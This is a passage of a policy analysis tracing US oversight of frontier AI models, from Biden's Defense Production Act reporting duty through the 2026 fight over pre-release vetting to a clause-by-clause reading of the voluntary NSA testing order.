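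### From a one-time survey to a proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as likely developers. On September 11 it proposed replacing the survey with a permanent system of quarterly reports and gave the public a month to comment.

Under the proposal, a company would email BIS by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 if it had trained a model above the threshold or acquired a large computing cluster, or planned to do either in the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to respond to any follow-up questions. A company that stopped doing reportable work would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop notifying BIS. BIS expected the answers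 to take new respondents a total of about 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, a small burden for firms of this size.

If a company planned its training well ahead, BIS would have learned of a model before it existed, earlier than any of the testing agreements guaranteed. But the quarterly schedule left gaps. A company that decided on April 20 to begin a two-month training run on May 1 would not have had to notify BIS until July 15, after the run had ended. Even if BIS sent its questions the same day, the company could have waited until August 14 to answer, and it could have released the model in the meantime without breaking the rule.

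### Why the order was not an approval scheme

Biden's order created a duty to share safety test results, although people sometimes describe it as an earlier version of government approval for AI models. It set no waiting period, no standard that a model had to meet and no procedure for stopping a release. Even if a company reported that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to keep the model off the market. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, correctly describes the duty but calls the review plans of spring 2026 "remarkably similar, and arguably more intrusive". He believed those plans would in effect require government sign-off before release, which the 2023 order did not.

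Some of the confusion probably comes from other parts of the order. Its statement of principles called for ways to test AI systems and reduce their risks "before they are put to use". The order also told the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways to regulate or oversee models that might help people make biological and other weapons, possibly including required safety evaluations. The administration was considering stricter rules, but these passages did not impose any on developers. The US AI Safety Institute tested models before release under its voluntary agreements, not under section 4.2.

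Loesel's larger worry is that modest requirements tend to grow. In China, he writes, companies at first only had to register their algorithms and undergo light security reviews, but regulators later began withholding approval from models whose safety or ideology did not satisfy them. The comparison is somewhat useful as a warning about what a later government might add. But Chinese officials could withhold approval, while an American company only had to file its report and answer the questions to comply. Even the Center for American Progress, which wants Congress to regulate frontier models, describes the order's two main sets of rules for AI and cloud companies as small compared with what the Trump administration has built.

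### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

The DPA dates from the Korean War. Lawfare observed that Congress wrote the Act's strongest powers, those over production, with steel mills and tank factories in mind. The reporting duty relied on a milder power in section 705, codified at 50 U.S.C. 4555.

The section, printed in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president require reports from "any person" and inspect records and premises as he finds necessary or appropriate to carry out the act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that he may collect information to study how well American industry can support the national defense. A person who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and a court can order compliance. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the risk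 of prison might well concern its executives.

BIS has long used this power for industry surveys, which usually cover subjects such as employment, supply chains, finances and research spending. In November 2026, for example, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers to find out what was holding back 3D printing in the defense industry, according to Newsroom America.

In the Federal Register, BIS argued that AI models belonged in the same category. Makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI, it said, so the government needed to know which companies were building advanced models and whether to encourage more of them. The armed forces could not depend on a model that behaved unpredictably or that an enemy could disable, so the government also needed test results and security details. BIS added that adversaries might use American models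 to develop weapons, and defense manufacturers might have to prepare countermeasures. The act's definition of national defense helped this argument because it includes homeland security as well as military production.

Critics thought the administration had stretched the act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, noted that concerns about "societal harms" such as discrimination and job losses had driven the order, while section 4.2 relied on a Cold War defense law. That criticism applies more to the order as a whole than to the reporting duty, which dealt mainly with security, weapons and hacking.

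The more serious objection is that BIS was turning a power to study industry into permanent oversight of product safety. A normal survey covers what manufacturers can supply to the military. The AI reports would also have covered what the public might do with a commercial product, and companies would have had to file them every quarter with no end date. Section 705 requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they begin it. That requirement is hard to reconcile with an open-ended program in which BIS could ask about anything "pertaining to the safety and reliability" of a model.

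The text still gives BIS considerable support. It mentions reports and recordkeeping, both of which can be ongoing, and it leaves much to the president's discretion. Under the 2003 sentence, the power "includes" industry studies, so it need not be limited to them. The questions about training plans, computing clusters and the security of weights seem close enough to an ordinary study of industrial capacity. The questions about biological weapons are harder to defend, because their link to the defense industry is that someone might one day need to build countermeasures. No court had ruled on these arguments by the time Trump revoked the order.

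The act also bars officials from publishing information that a company has asked them to keep confidential, unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully discloses such information commits a crime. BIS proposed to treat everything it received as confidential. Companies could therefore report a dangerous finding without alerting competitors or attackers, but outside researchers could not check whether the reports were complete or whether officials had acted on them.

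### The revocation and what remained

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. The duty had existed for less than 15 months, and BIS had not finished its rule. FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231*, a database entry for the rulemaking, lists only the September 2024 proposal.

The revocation did not change the DPA. As long as section 705 remains in force, a president could order new reports from AI developers without asking Congress. Such an order would face the same objections, and this time a company might raise them in court.

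The section could expire, because most of the DPA lapses unless Congress renews it. The act was due to lapse on September 30, 2026. A draft stopgap spending bill moved the date to December 11, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), and the stopgap became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a longer renewal, to September 2031, but the bill had no Senate companion as of mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

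If the act lapses, section 705 entitles the president to collect information for two more years. But the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* does not list the section among the provisions exempt from expiry. A president who tried to revive the reporting duty after a lapse would first have to persuade a court that the two-year extension still applied.

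## The proposals of spring 2026 and the fight over them

For more than a year after revoking Biden's order, the Trump administration showed no interest in replacing it. Weeks after the revocation, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in a speech in Paris and said that success in AI would come from building it, according to a later Axios report. By May 2026 the White House was drafting an order to give the government early access to new models, mostly in reaction to one particular model.

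### Why Mythos Preview alarmed officials

Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April because the model could find flaws in software and potentially exploit them, MeriTalk reported. Large programs nearly always contain flaws that nobody has noticed. Who gets access to such a model, and in what order, matters because defenders who get it first can repair these flaws before attackers use them to break in.

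Officials had known about Mythos since February, an official told Politico in an interview quoted in The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn*. By April they were worried about power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting to warn them about the model, according to Binkley and O'Brien's *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026).

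The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk only weeks earlier. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos anyway and that other agencies were pressing for access. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in April, and the White House began drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation.

The people in charge of AI policy had also changed. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the administration's leading opponent of AI regulation, left his post as AI and crypto czar in March. Wiles and Bessent told associates that they would take a more active part in AI policy, according to a *New York Times* report summarized in Free Malaysia Today's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release*.

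Some outsiders thought the alarm excessive. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* noted that researchers at the security firm AISLE had found that open-source models could detect many of the flaws Anthropic had publicized. But detecting a flaw is only part of an attack, and British testers had seen Mythos Preview take over an entire simulated network. AISLE's result is a better argument against relying on a review of American companies' models, since much of the ability was already available elsewhere.

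### Several plans at once

The *Times* first reported the plans on May 4. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *White House Considers Vetting AI Models Before They Are Released*, the White House was discussing an executive order to create a working group of tech executives and government officials that would consider ways to oversee new models. One possibility was a formal government review. Some officials preferred a system that would give the government first access to a model but no power to block its release. White House staff had already described some of the plans to executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

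The *Times*'s sources compared the possible review to Britain's, in which, they said, several government bodies make sure that models meet safety standards. But the British tests depend on the companies' consent.

Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* described a separate plan. The National Cyber Director's office was working on a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. One of Axios' two sources said the work had begun before Mythos came out. The plan covered only AI that governments use, so a company could have released an untested model to everyone else.

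Politico reported that the order might also forbid companies from "interfering" with the government's use of AI, according to Gizmodo's *Trump’s Potential New AI Executive Order May Take a Swipe at Anthropic*. Some officials wanted companies to submit their models for review as a condition of winning government contracts, according to *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (Mitchell, 2026), a story for the conservative Daily Signal.

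| Plan | Who wanted it | Who would lead or take part | Who described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working group to design oversight | No named backer | NSA, National Cyber Director, Director of National Intelligence | Unnamed officials and people briefed on the talks, to the *Times* |
| Formal review before release | Kevin Hassett, publicly, from May 6 | Possibly CAISI | Unnamed sources, then Hassett on television |
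| First access without power to block | "Some officials" | Not reported | Unnamed people briefed on the talks, to the *Times* |
| Tests of models that governments use | National Cyber Director's office | The Pentagon | Two unnamed sources, to Axios |
| Review as a condition of government contracts | "Some officials" | Not reported | Unnamed sources, to Mitchell |
| Ban on "interfering" with government use | No named backer | Not reported | Four of Politico's seven unnamed sources |

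Only Hassett backed any of these plans under his own name. A single order could have contained several of them. News coverage blurred the differences. The *Times* had described options for a working group to consider, including one with no power to block a release, but the Tom's Hardware headline that week was about "mandatory government vetting".

The White House told nearly every reporter that policy announcements would come from the president and that anything else was "speculation". It said this to Axios in April and to the *Times*, Politico and the Daily Signal in May. It was still saying so on May 20, a day before the planned signing, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. By then White House staff had begun briefing companies on the contents of the order. The statement did not deny any particular plan, so it is weak evidence against the reports.

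### "Just like an FDA drug"

On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, confirmed on Fox Business that the administration was considering an order under which risky models would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". He said the order, or whatever else the White House used, would probably apply first to Mythos. Meanwhile, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was working with Anthropic to make sure the model had been "tested left and right" before a wide release.

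The Food and Drug Administration keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. The same rule for AI would be a licensing system, with the burden of proof on the developer. It would go well beyond first access, and beyond anything in Biden's order. It would also require a test that can prove a model safe, which neither the British nor the American institute had.

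Hassett's remark made the tech industry anxious for nearly a day, according to a Politico story that Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess* summarizes. Wiles responded that evening from a new account on X, writing that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) dates the post to the same Wednesday. She promised an effort led by America's innovators, "not bureaucracy". Wiles did not mention the FDA or rule out a review, so lobbyists still could not tell what the White House wanted. One told Politico that there was "no clarity" and that different factions had different views.

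Sacks said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground* that an "FDA for AI" would solve "a problem I don't think we have". He was concerned that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, whatever American companies did. He wanted defenders to use AI to find and patch flaws before then.

The FDA comparison also misdescribes the kind of agency the administration had in mind. In *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, Görgen (2026) points out that Congress created the FDA, the public can comment on its rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The administration was moving toward classified tests by the NSA, whose work is secret by default. Görgen adds that an intelligence agency with early access learns what a model can do for the agency as well as what harm it might cause. The *Times*'s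 sources support this point, saying that officials were also assessing whether new models could be useful to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

### The draft

Cairncross's office began working with the major AI companies on the order in late April. The office asked company representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements at the start of meetings, and they told it which wording they could not accept. The draft skipped the usual round of comments from all affected agencies, according to a source cited in TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026). If that is right, some of the affected companies knew more about the order than some of the affected agencies did.

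An earlier version would have required companies to give officials early access, Mitchell's sources said, but by May 20 only a voluntary scheme remained. The agencies had also fought over who would run it. The Commerce Department wanted to keep the lead through CAISI, while the intelligence agencies wanted the job, according to *Washington Post* reporting cited in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

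Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked text in full. As in the order that Trump later signed, the NSA's director would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to those models for up to 90 days and work with it to select trusted partners for early access. Under a separate clause, nothing in the section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

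Under the text, the 90 days would come before a model's planned release to "other trusted partners", which can be much earlier than its public release. Most press accounts said they would come before the public release. Anthropic gave its partners access two months before the public and announced that access on April 7. Ninety days earlier was January 7, almost seven weeks before the company's own staff got an early version. Anthropic would have had to make its partners wait to give the government the full 90 days.

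The companies therefore had reason to care about the number of days, even in a voluntary scheme. Three people told Politico that industry officials pushed to cut it from 90 to 14, which is ten business days and half the European minimum (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*).

### May 21

The White House invited company leaders to an Oval Office signing on the afternoon of May 21. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way to Washington, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026).

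Trump told reporters that he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it", but he did not say which ones. He said that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, that he did not want to get in the way of that lead, and that the order "could have been a blocker".

A senior White House official and two other people told Politico that Sacks had raised objections to the order with Trump. Sacks had reviewed the order that week, and White House officials thought he supported it. He began to voice concerns on Wednesday night and called the president on Thursday morning without telling even his own staff, the official said. Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment. The *Washington Post*, in a report reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026), adds that he had told officials he could live with the order, though he wanted a shorter window.

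It is much less clear whether Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made any difference. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* says both spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The *Post* also credited them with helping to persuade him, but one of its sources said the calls took place on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had announced the postponement. Musk called the *Post*'s story false, saying that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Meta likewise said Zuckerberg had talked to Trump only afterward.

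The denials are consistent with the *Post*'s later timing for the calls but contradict Axios's. If the calls came in the afternoon, they cannot have caused the cancellation, though they could have affected what happened next. The same *Post* source said Trump told his staff after the calls that the order could not move forward.

Four people told Politico that the delay was also partly due to the guest list, because several chief executives could not come at short notice and planned to send deputies. One of Axios's sources gave another reason, saying that Trump "just hates regulation".

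Some AI companies reportedly supported the order. One unnamed person told Semafor that OpenAI supported it, and Politico described the company as supportive of its general outline. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had said on the record that the company wanted to innovate "in concert with the government", a statement that did not endorse a particular draft. Kahn reports that Anthropic had also indicated its support. A senior White House official told Politico that all the companies had agreed to abide by the scheme.

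The White House was divided, sometimes within the same office. Semafor reported that the opponents found allies among officials at the National Economic Council, whose director had proposed the FDA model two weeks earlier.

### The case against the order

Sacks objected mainly to delay, telling Trump that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow them down and that China could take the lead. He also feared that the scheme would hold up small updates to existing models. Officials replied that the window was only "up to" 90 days and that minor updates would not have to wait. They were right about the window, but the leaked draft contained no exemption for minor updates and no rule for deciding when an updated model needed a new review.

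The government's capacity was another problem. Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law professors who favored the order, doubted that CAISI could keep up. They cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed to a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. At that rate, if each review took the full 90 days, testers would be reviewing about six models at any time.

How much a delay would hurt an American company depends on how soon others catch up. If Sacks was right that Chinese models would have similar abilities within six months, a 90-day wait would use up half of the company's lead. But defenders would also have only six months to find and repair flaws before foreign attackers had comparable tools, which makes early access more urgent. The draft was meant to give defenders time for that work. Sacks's forecast therefore supports a short review better than no review.

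His other argument was that a voluntary scheme could become de facto licensing and that a later administration could misuse it. Officials answered that the order would not bind future presidents anyway. That is true, but its ban on licensing would not bind them either. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a voluntary program can become a template for a mandatory one, and that a secret NSA test would give officials some power to favor some companies over others.

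Sacks's fear was reasonable, but informal control had already begun without an order. The White House had blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, according to press reports cited by Kahn, who calls this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process". OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as good at hacking, yet the government did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI widened access to it. A company in Anthropic's position had no published rules to rely on and no deadline for a decision. Dropping the order would have left that arrangement in place, which is why Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the order's opponents were defeating their own purpose. They also expected a White House with no settled process to hastily impose something harsher after a serious AI-enabled attack.

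### The case for the order, and for more

Administration officials who supported a review disagreed about how far it should go. Politico's sources described Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his under secretary Emil Michael as "AI hawks", who feared that China or others would obtain and misuse the most capable models. Hegseth thought the draft was too weak. Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily show the government their models before release, and Cairncross was trying to find terms the industry would accept.

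They argued that someone has to look for the dangers before attackers do, and that the government could now do some of this itself. A former federal official who had seen the draft said in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* that earlier tests had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, which explained what they expected a model to do. Agencies now felt ready to test models on their own. Some officials also told the *Post* that without a review, China could turn new American models against the United States.

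The populist right wanted much more. In the week of the planned signing, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 other conservatives signed an open letter urging the president to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. The conservative group Humans First organized the letter. The signatories wanted something close to the FDA-style approval Hassett had described, and they were motivated as much by distrust of Silicon Valley as by concern about hacking. Among Trump's voters, much of the hostility to AI comes from fears about jobs, electricity bills and children, and testing models for hacking ability would not address those fears.

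Polls suggested that voters agreed with these conservatives. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, found that 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to be able to block those that threatened national security. Blocking is the more drastic power, but it probably drew more support because respondents were asked about models already presumed dangerous, whereas in practice it is hard to find out whether a model is dangerous. In a separate YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, 82% of voters supported early government access. Both results show that a review would have been popular, but they are little evidence of how much delay or cost voters would accept.

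### Which reports the signed order bore out

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the order within days. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that it could not put off a framework forever, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Sacks joined a White House meeting by phone on Monday, June 1, and Trump approved the order that night and signed it the next day. The signed version set the window at up to 30 days, and WIRED found few other substantive changes.

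The signed order offers the government first access to models but no power to block them, which closely matches the option that the *Times* attributed to "some officials" on May 4. The NSA and the National Cyber Director both got a role, as the *Times* had reported. The leaked draft does not mention the Director of National Intelligence or a standing group of executives and officials. Instead, the agencies were to design the framework with developers.

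Mandatory review was not adopted, and how close it came is uncertain. It was more than a rumor, because Hassett described it on television and Mitchell's sources described a draft that required early access. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the* calls the episode a "brief flirtation" with licensing. That seems fair, since Wiles began to back away from the proposal the day Hassett made it.

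The leaked draft also omits the contract condition, the ban on "interfering", and the plan for Pentagon testing of models that governments use. The reports may still be accurate, because Axios had described the testing plan as a separate framework and the White House could pursue all three through its rules for buying technology.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) says that the canceled May draft had "stricter requirements" and that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for the language against mandatory licensing. The draft's longer window was stricter, but the draft was already voluntary and contained the same language on licensing. If Sacks and Baasch won that language, they did so before the signing was canceled.

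Mitchell's May 20 story was among the more accurate. She correctly predicted a voluntary scheme and a 60-day deadline for the framework, but she expected Cairncross's office to write it, and that job went to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. Her sources had also said that the order would put off deciding what to do if testers found a model dangerous, and the draft had no provision for that.

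## Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed the order in private on June 2, 2026, twelve days after he called off the first signing. It has five sections. Section 1 gives its purpose, and section 5 contains the usual legal provisions. Sections 2 and 4 deal with defending computer systems and prosecuting hackers. The provisions on reviewing AI models are all in section 3, which runs to fewer than 400 words in the Federal Register.

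### Cyber defense and prosecution

Section 2 gives federal agencies 30 days to start strengthening their computer systems. It also requires the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms that reported flaws are real and helps distribute patches. CISA is to help local governments, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

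Access to a powerful model may not help these organizations much. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Ferren observes that finding flaws is often easier than fixing them, and that school districts and water plants struggle to install the patches they already have. CISA has lost about a third of its workforce since 2025, and the president's 2027 budget would cut its funding by a further $707 million, according to an annotated copy of the order from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse.

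Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. It creates no new crime. The May draft had the same section, and Görgen contrasted that draft's criminal liability for users with voluntary compliance for the companies that build the models.

### The classified benchmark

Section 3 puts the secretaries of the Treasury, Defense (acting through the NSA's director) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA's director) in charge. They had until August 1 to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They share the resulting assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company isn't guaranteed to see the assessment of its own model.

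The order then gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director. It is unclear which determination this means, though grammatically it is most likely the choice of threshold. Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, took it to be the decision about when to share assessments. Most other readers, including Defense One (2026), think the director decides which individual models are covered. If he only sets the threshold, other agencies, or even the developers, could run the test themselves to find out whether a model is covered. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives some support to this reading, describing the benchmark as one "against which industry may assess their models". If he judges each model, a company cannot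 be sure whether its model is covered until he has ruled.

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained that a company can decline the program but "can't decline the label". Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) also reported that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. That reading of the order is correct, but before release the NSA can test only what a developer lets it use. A company that withholds its model can probably avoid the label until launch. The label imposes no duty on the developer, although customers and other agencies may treat it as a warning.

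Setting the threshold is difficult. James Sanders of CNAS points out that a fixed threshold would cover a growing share of models as the technology spreads, while a rising one would cover only the most advanced. Under a rising threshold, a model as dangerous as Mythos Preview could eventually escape review because better ones exist. Nguyen adds that a model that looks unremarkable on its own can become a potent hacking tool once someone connects it to other software, so testers also have to decide what tools to give it.

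David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, wrote that the order was meant for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not for small updates, such as the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 (post reproduced in NewsBusters, *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026). The order itself does not contain this limit, so the limit applies only if the NSA includes it in its threshold. The White House also said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". In August, however, a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

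A developer could calculate in advance whether it had to report under Biden's order. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned its clients that under Trump's order, a developer may not know whether a model is covered until the NSA has tested it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that the government should keep some technical details secret but publish the kinds of ability that lead to designation. The order would allow this, because it requires only the benchmarking process to be classified. But the administration decided not to publish the framework it finished in August, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reported.

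### What the 30 days come before

The second half of section 3 requires the same officials to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other outside group. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The developer could then let the government use the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and officials would choose those partners together.

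The window comes before the release to partners, as in the May draft. Many reports, including *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026), described it as coming before the public release. The order sets no timetable for public release.

For Mythos Preview, the window would have opened on March 8, which was 30 days before Anthropic announced access for its partners and 93 days before the public got a Mythos-level model. Anthropic's staff had started using Mythos Preview on February 24, so the NSA would have had 12 days to test and designate the model before the window opened.

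That is tight but possible, and it gives some support to Sacks, who called the shorter window a "game changer" because companies could comply "without delaying new model releases". His argument is weaker for a company that normally releases a model to everyone at once. Such a company would have to add a partner stage or treat its public launch as the end of the window, which the order does not mention.

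### One model's path through the order

Suppose a company has just finished a model called Kestrel, which it believes is unusually good at hacking. The company wants to take part in the framework and release Kestrel as soon as it can. Few of the details in the table come from the order, and the dates are only an example.

| Day | What happens | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company asks the government whether Kestrel is covered | Which agency to ask, and how early |
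| 1–12 | The NSA runs its benchmark | How long the NSA may take, and whether these days count toward the 30 |
| 12 | The NSA's director designates Kestrel | How the company can dispute the decision |
| 14 | The company gives the government access | Whether testers get the weights or only a chat interface, and whether the safeguards are on |
| 14–44 | Officials examine Kestrel | Which agency does the testing, what it looks for and whether it writes a report |
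| 44 | Selected banks and power companies get Kestrel | What makes a partner "trusted", and who decides if the company and officials disagree |
| 110 | The company releases Kestrel to the public | How long early access may last, and whether the government keeps its own access |

The order's largest gap is in what happens if the tests go badly. Suppose that on day 30 officials discover that Kestrel can take over a power company's network without help. The order does not require them to tell the company or require the company to fix the problem, and it gives no official the power to postpone day 44. The company might well agree to wait, and an agency might have some other legal power to stop it, but section 3 would not decide the outcome. In Rosen and O’Brien’s *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Theo Bearman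 wanted the framework to set clear expectations for how companies act on findings before they pass a model on.

The company can also refuse at any point by declining to ask about Kestrel, withholding access after the designation, or choosing its own partners. The order has no penalty for any of this and no fallback procedure. A company that never releases Kestrel and uses it only for its own research would not reach the 30-day stage. Sanders thinks this could encourage developers to keep more of their work internal, and Joe O'Brien, one of the editors of the IAPS comments, wanted the NSA to benchmark internal models too.

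It is also unclear whether outside testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, count as "trusted partners". If they do, they could not start testing until the government's window ends, a month later than they otherwise could. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper released on the day of the signing, OpenAI asks that companies remain free to share models with outside evaluators before or during a government review.

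### The clause against licensing

Section 3(c) provides only that nobody should read section 3 as authorizing a new licensing, preclearance or permitting regime. That is narrower than Sacks's claim that the order "expressly forbids" one. An official could not cite section 3 as authority to block Kestrel, but section 3(c) does not prohibit licensing under another law, and section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing powers.

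Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the order builds much of what a mandatory system would need but leaves participation voluntary. It considers hacking a good place to start because testing it is fairly objective, since a model either exploits a flaw or doesn't. Its main objection is that a voluntary system cannot bind the developers who most need to be bound, such as a reckless company or one that stops cooperating. That objection is right, but the article is somewhat optimistic about how objective the testing can be. Testers can measure whether a model breaks into a particular system, but they still have to decide how much hacking ability is too much.

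### No statute and no enforceable rights

The order opens by citing the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" without naming a particular law. That authority is enough for him to direct his own officials to design a test and offer it to companies. Biden's order cited the Defense Production Act when it required companies to report. Trump's order contains nothing comparable, so a company that refuses access commits no offense under it.

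The companies cannot enforce the order either. Section 5(c), a routine clause in executive orders, bars anyone from using the order to claim a right against the government in court. If officials kept using Kestrel for 50 days, the company could not sue merely because the order allows 30. A bank left off the partner list could not rely on the order to challenge its exclusion.

The same problem affects the promise of "appropriate" protection for confidential information and intellectual property. A company can enforce that promise only through a contract or some other law. Ropes & Gray advised developers to study the terms before opting in. The Congressional Research Service adds that participants may face probing questions about a model's design and training data, and that collecting these details in federal systems could attract attackers.

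Outsiders are even less able to check the process. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies on Congress's behalf. Hickok contrasts this with drug and vehicle regulators, which usually publish their criteria and keep records that courts can review. The comparison is fair, although those regulators can also keep products off the market, which the NSA cannot do under this order.

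### What changed after the May draft

The leaked draft that Gizmodo printed is nearly identical to the signed order. Apart from small changes of wording, they differ in two ways, both in section 3 and both identified in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. The signed order shortens the government's window from 90 days to 30. It also tells the lead agencies to consult the Secretary of Commerce "through" the director of NIST, while the draft told them to consult the director.

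The second change gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a formal role in the process but little power. The lead agencies must consult his department about the benchmark and the framework but can disregard its advice. The NSA's director must consult several named officials before making his determination, but none of them are from Commerce.

Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". The two texts are practically the same, but Cooksey's conclusion understates what Sacks had achieved earlier if a source who spoke to Axios is right. The source said Sacks had secured a voluntary framework when others wanted a mandatory one, and an agreement that the order should apply only to advanced models. The cut to 30 days was also a real concession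 to developers.

### Why the companies approved

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step. Anthropic said the order would strengthen American leadership in AI and that the company looked forward to helping the White House carry it out. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that safety rules should come from democratic institutions, with input from technical experts and the public.

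In its policy paper, OpenAI wanted Congress to require that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release. Under its proposal, CAISI could recommend changes but not block a launch, and if it missed a deadline set by law, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded. This would have been stricter than Trump's order for companies that would rather not take part, and more predictable for those that do.

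The companies' praise for the order is weak evidence that they liked its details, because they had other reasons to welcome it. Ferren expects the leading American developers to take part, if only to head off more invasive regulation. Caleb Withers of CNAS observes that they will keep in mind what the government can do to them, especially since Anthropic remained a designated supply-chain risk.

### Too light, or too much discretion

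In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, CSIS doubted that the order would change much in practice. The order's provisions on sharing models are voluntary, and most major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. CSIS saw the order mainly as extending this practice to more agencies. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, was harsher, saying that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans" (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026).

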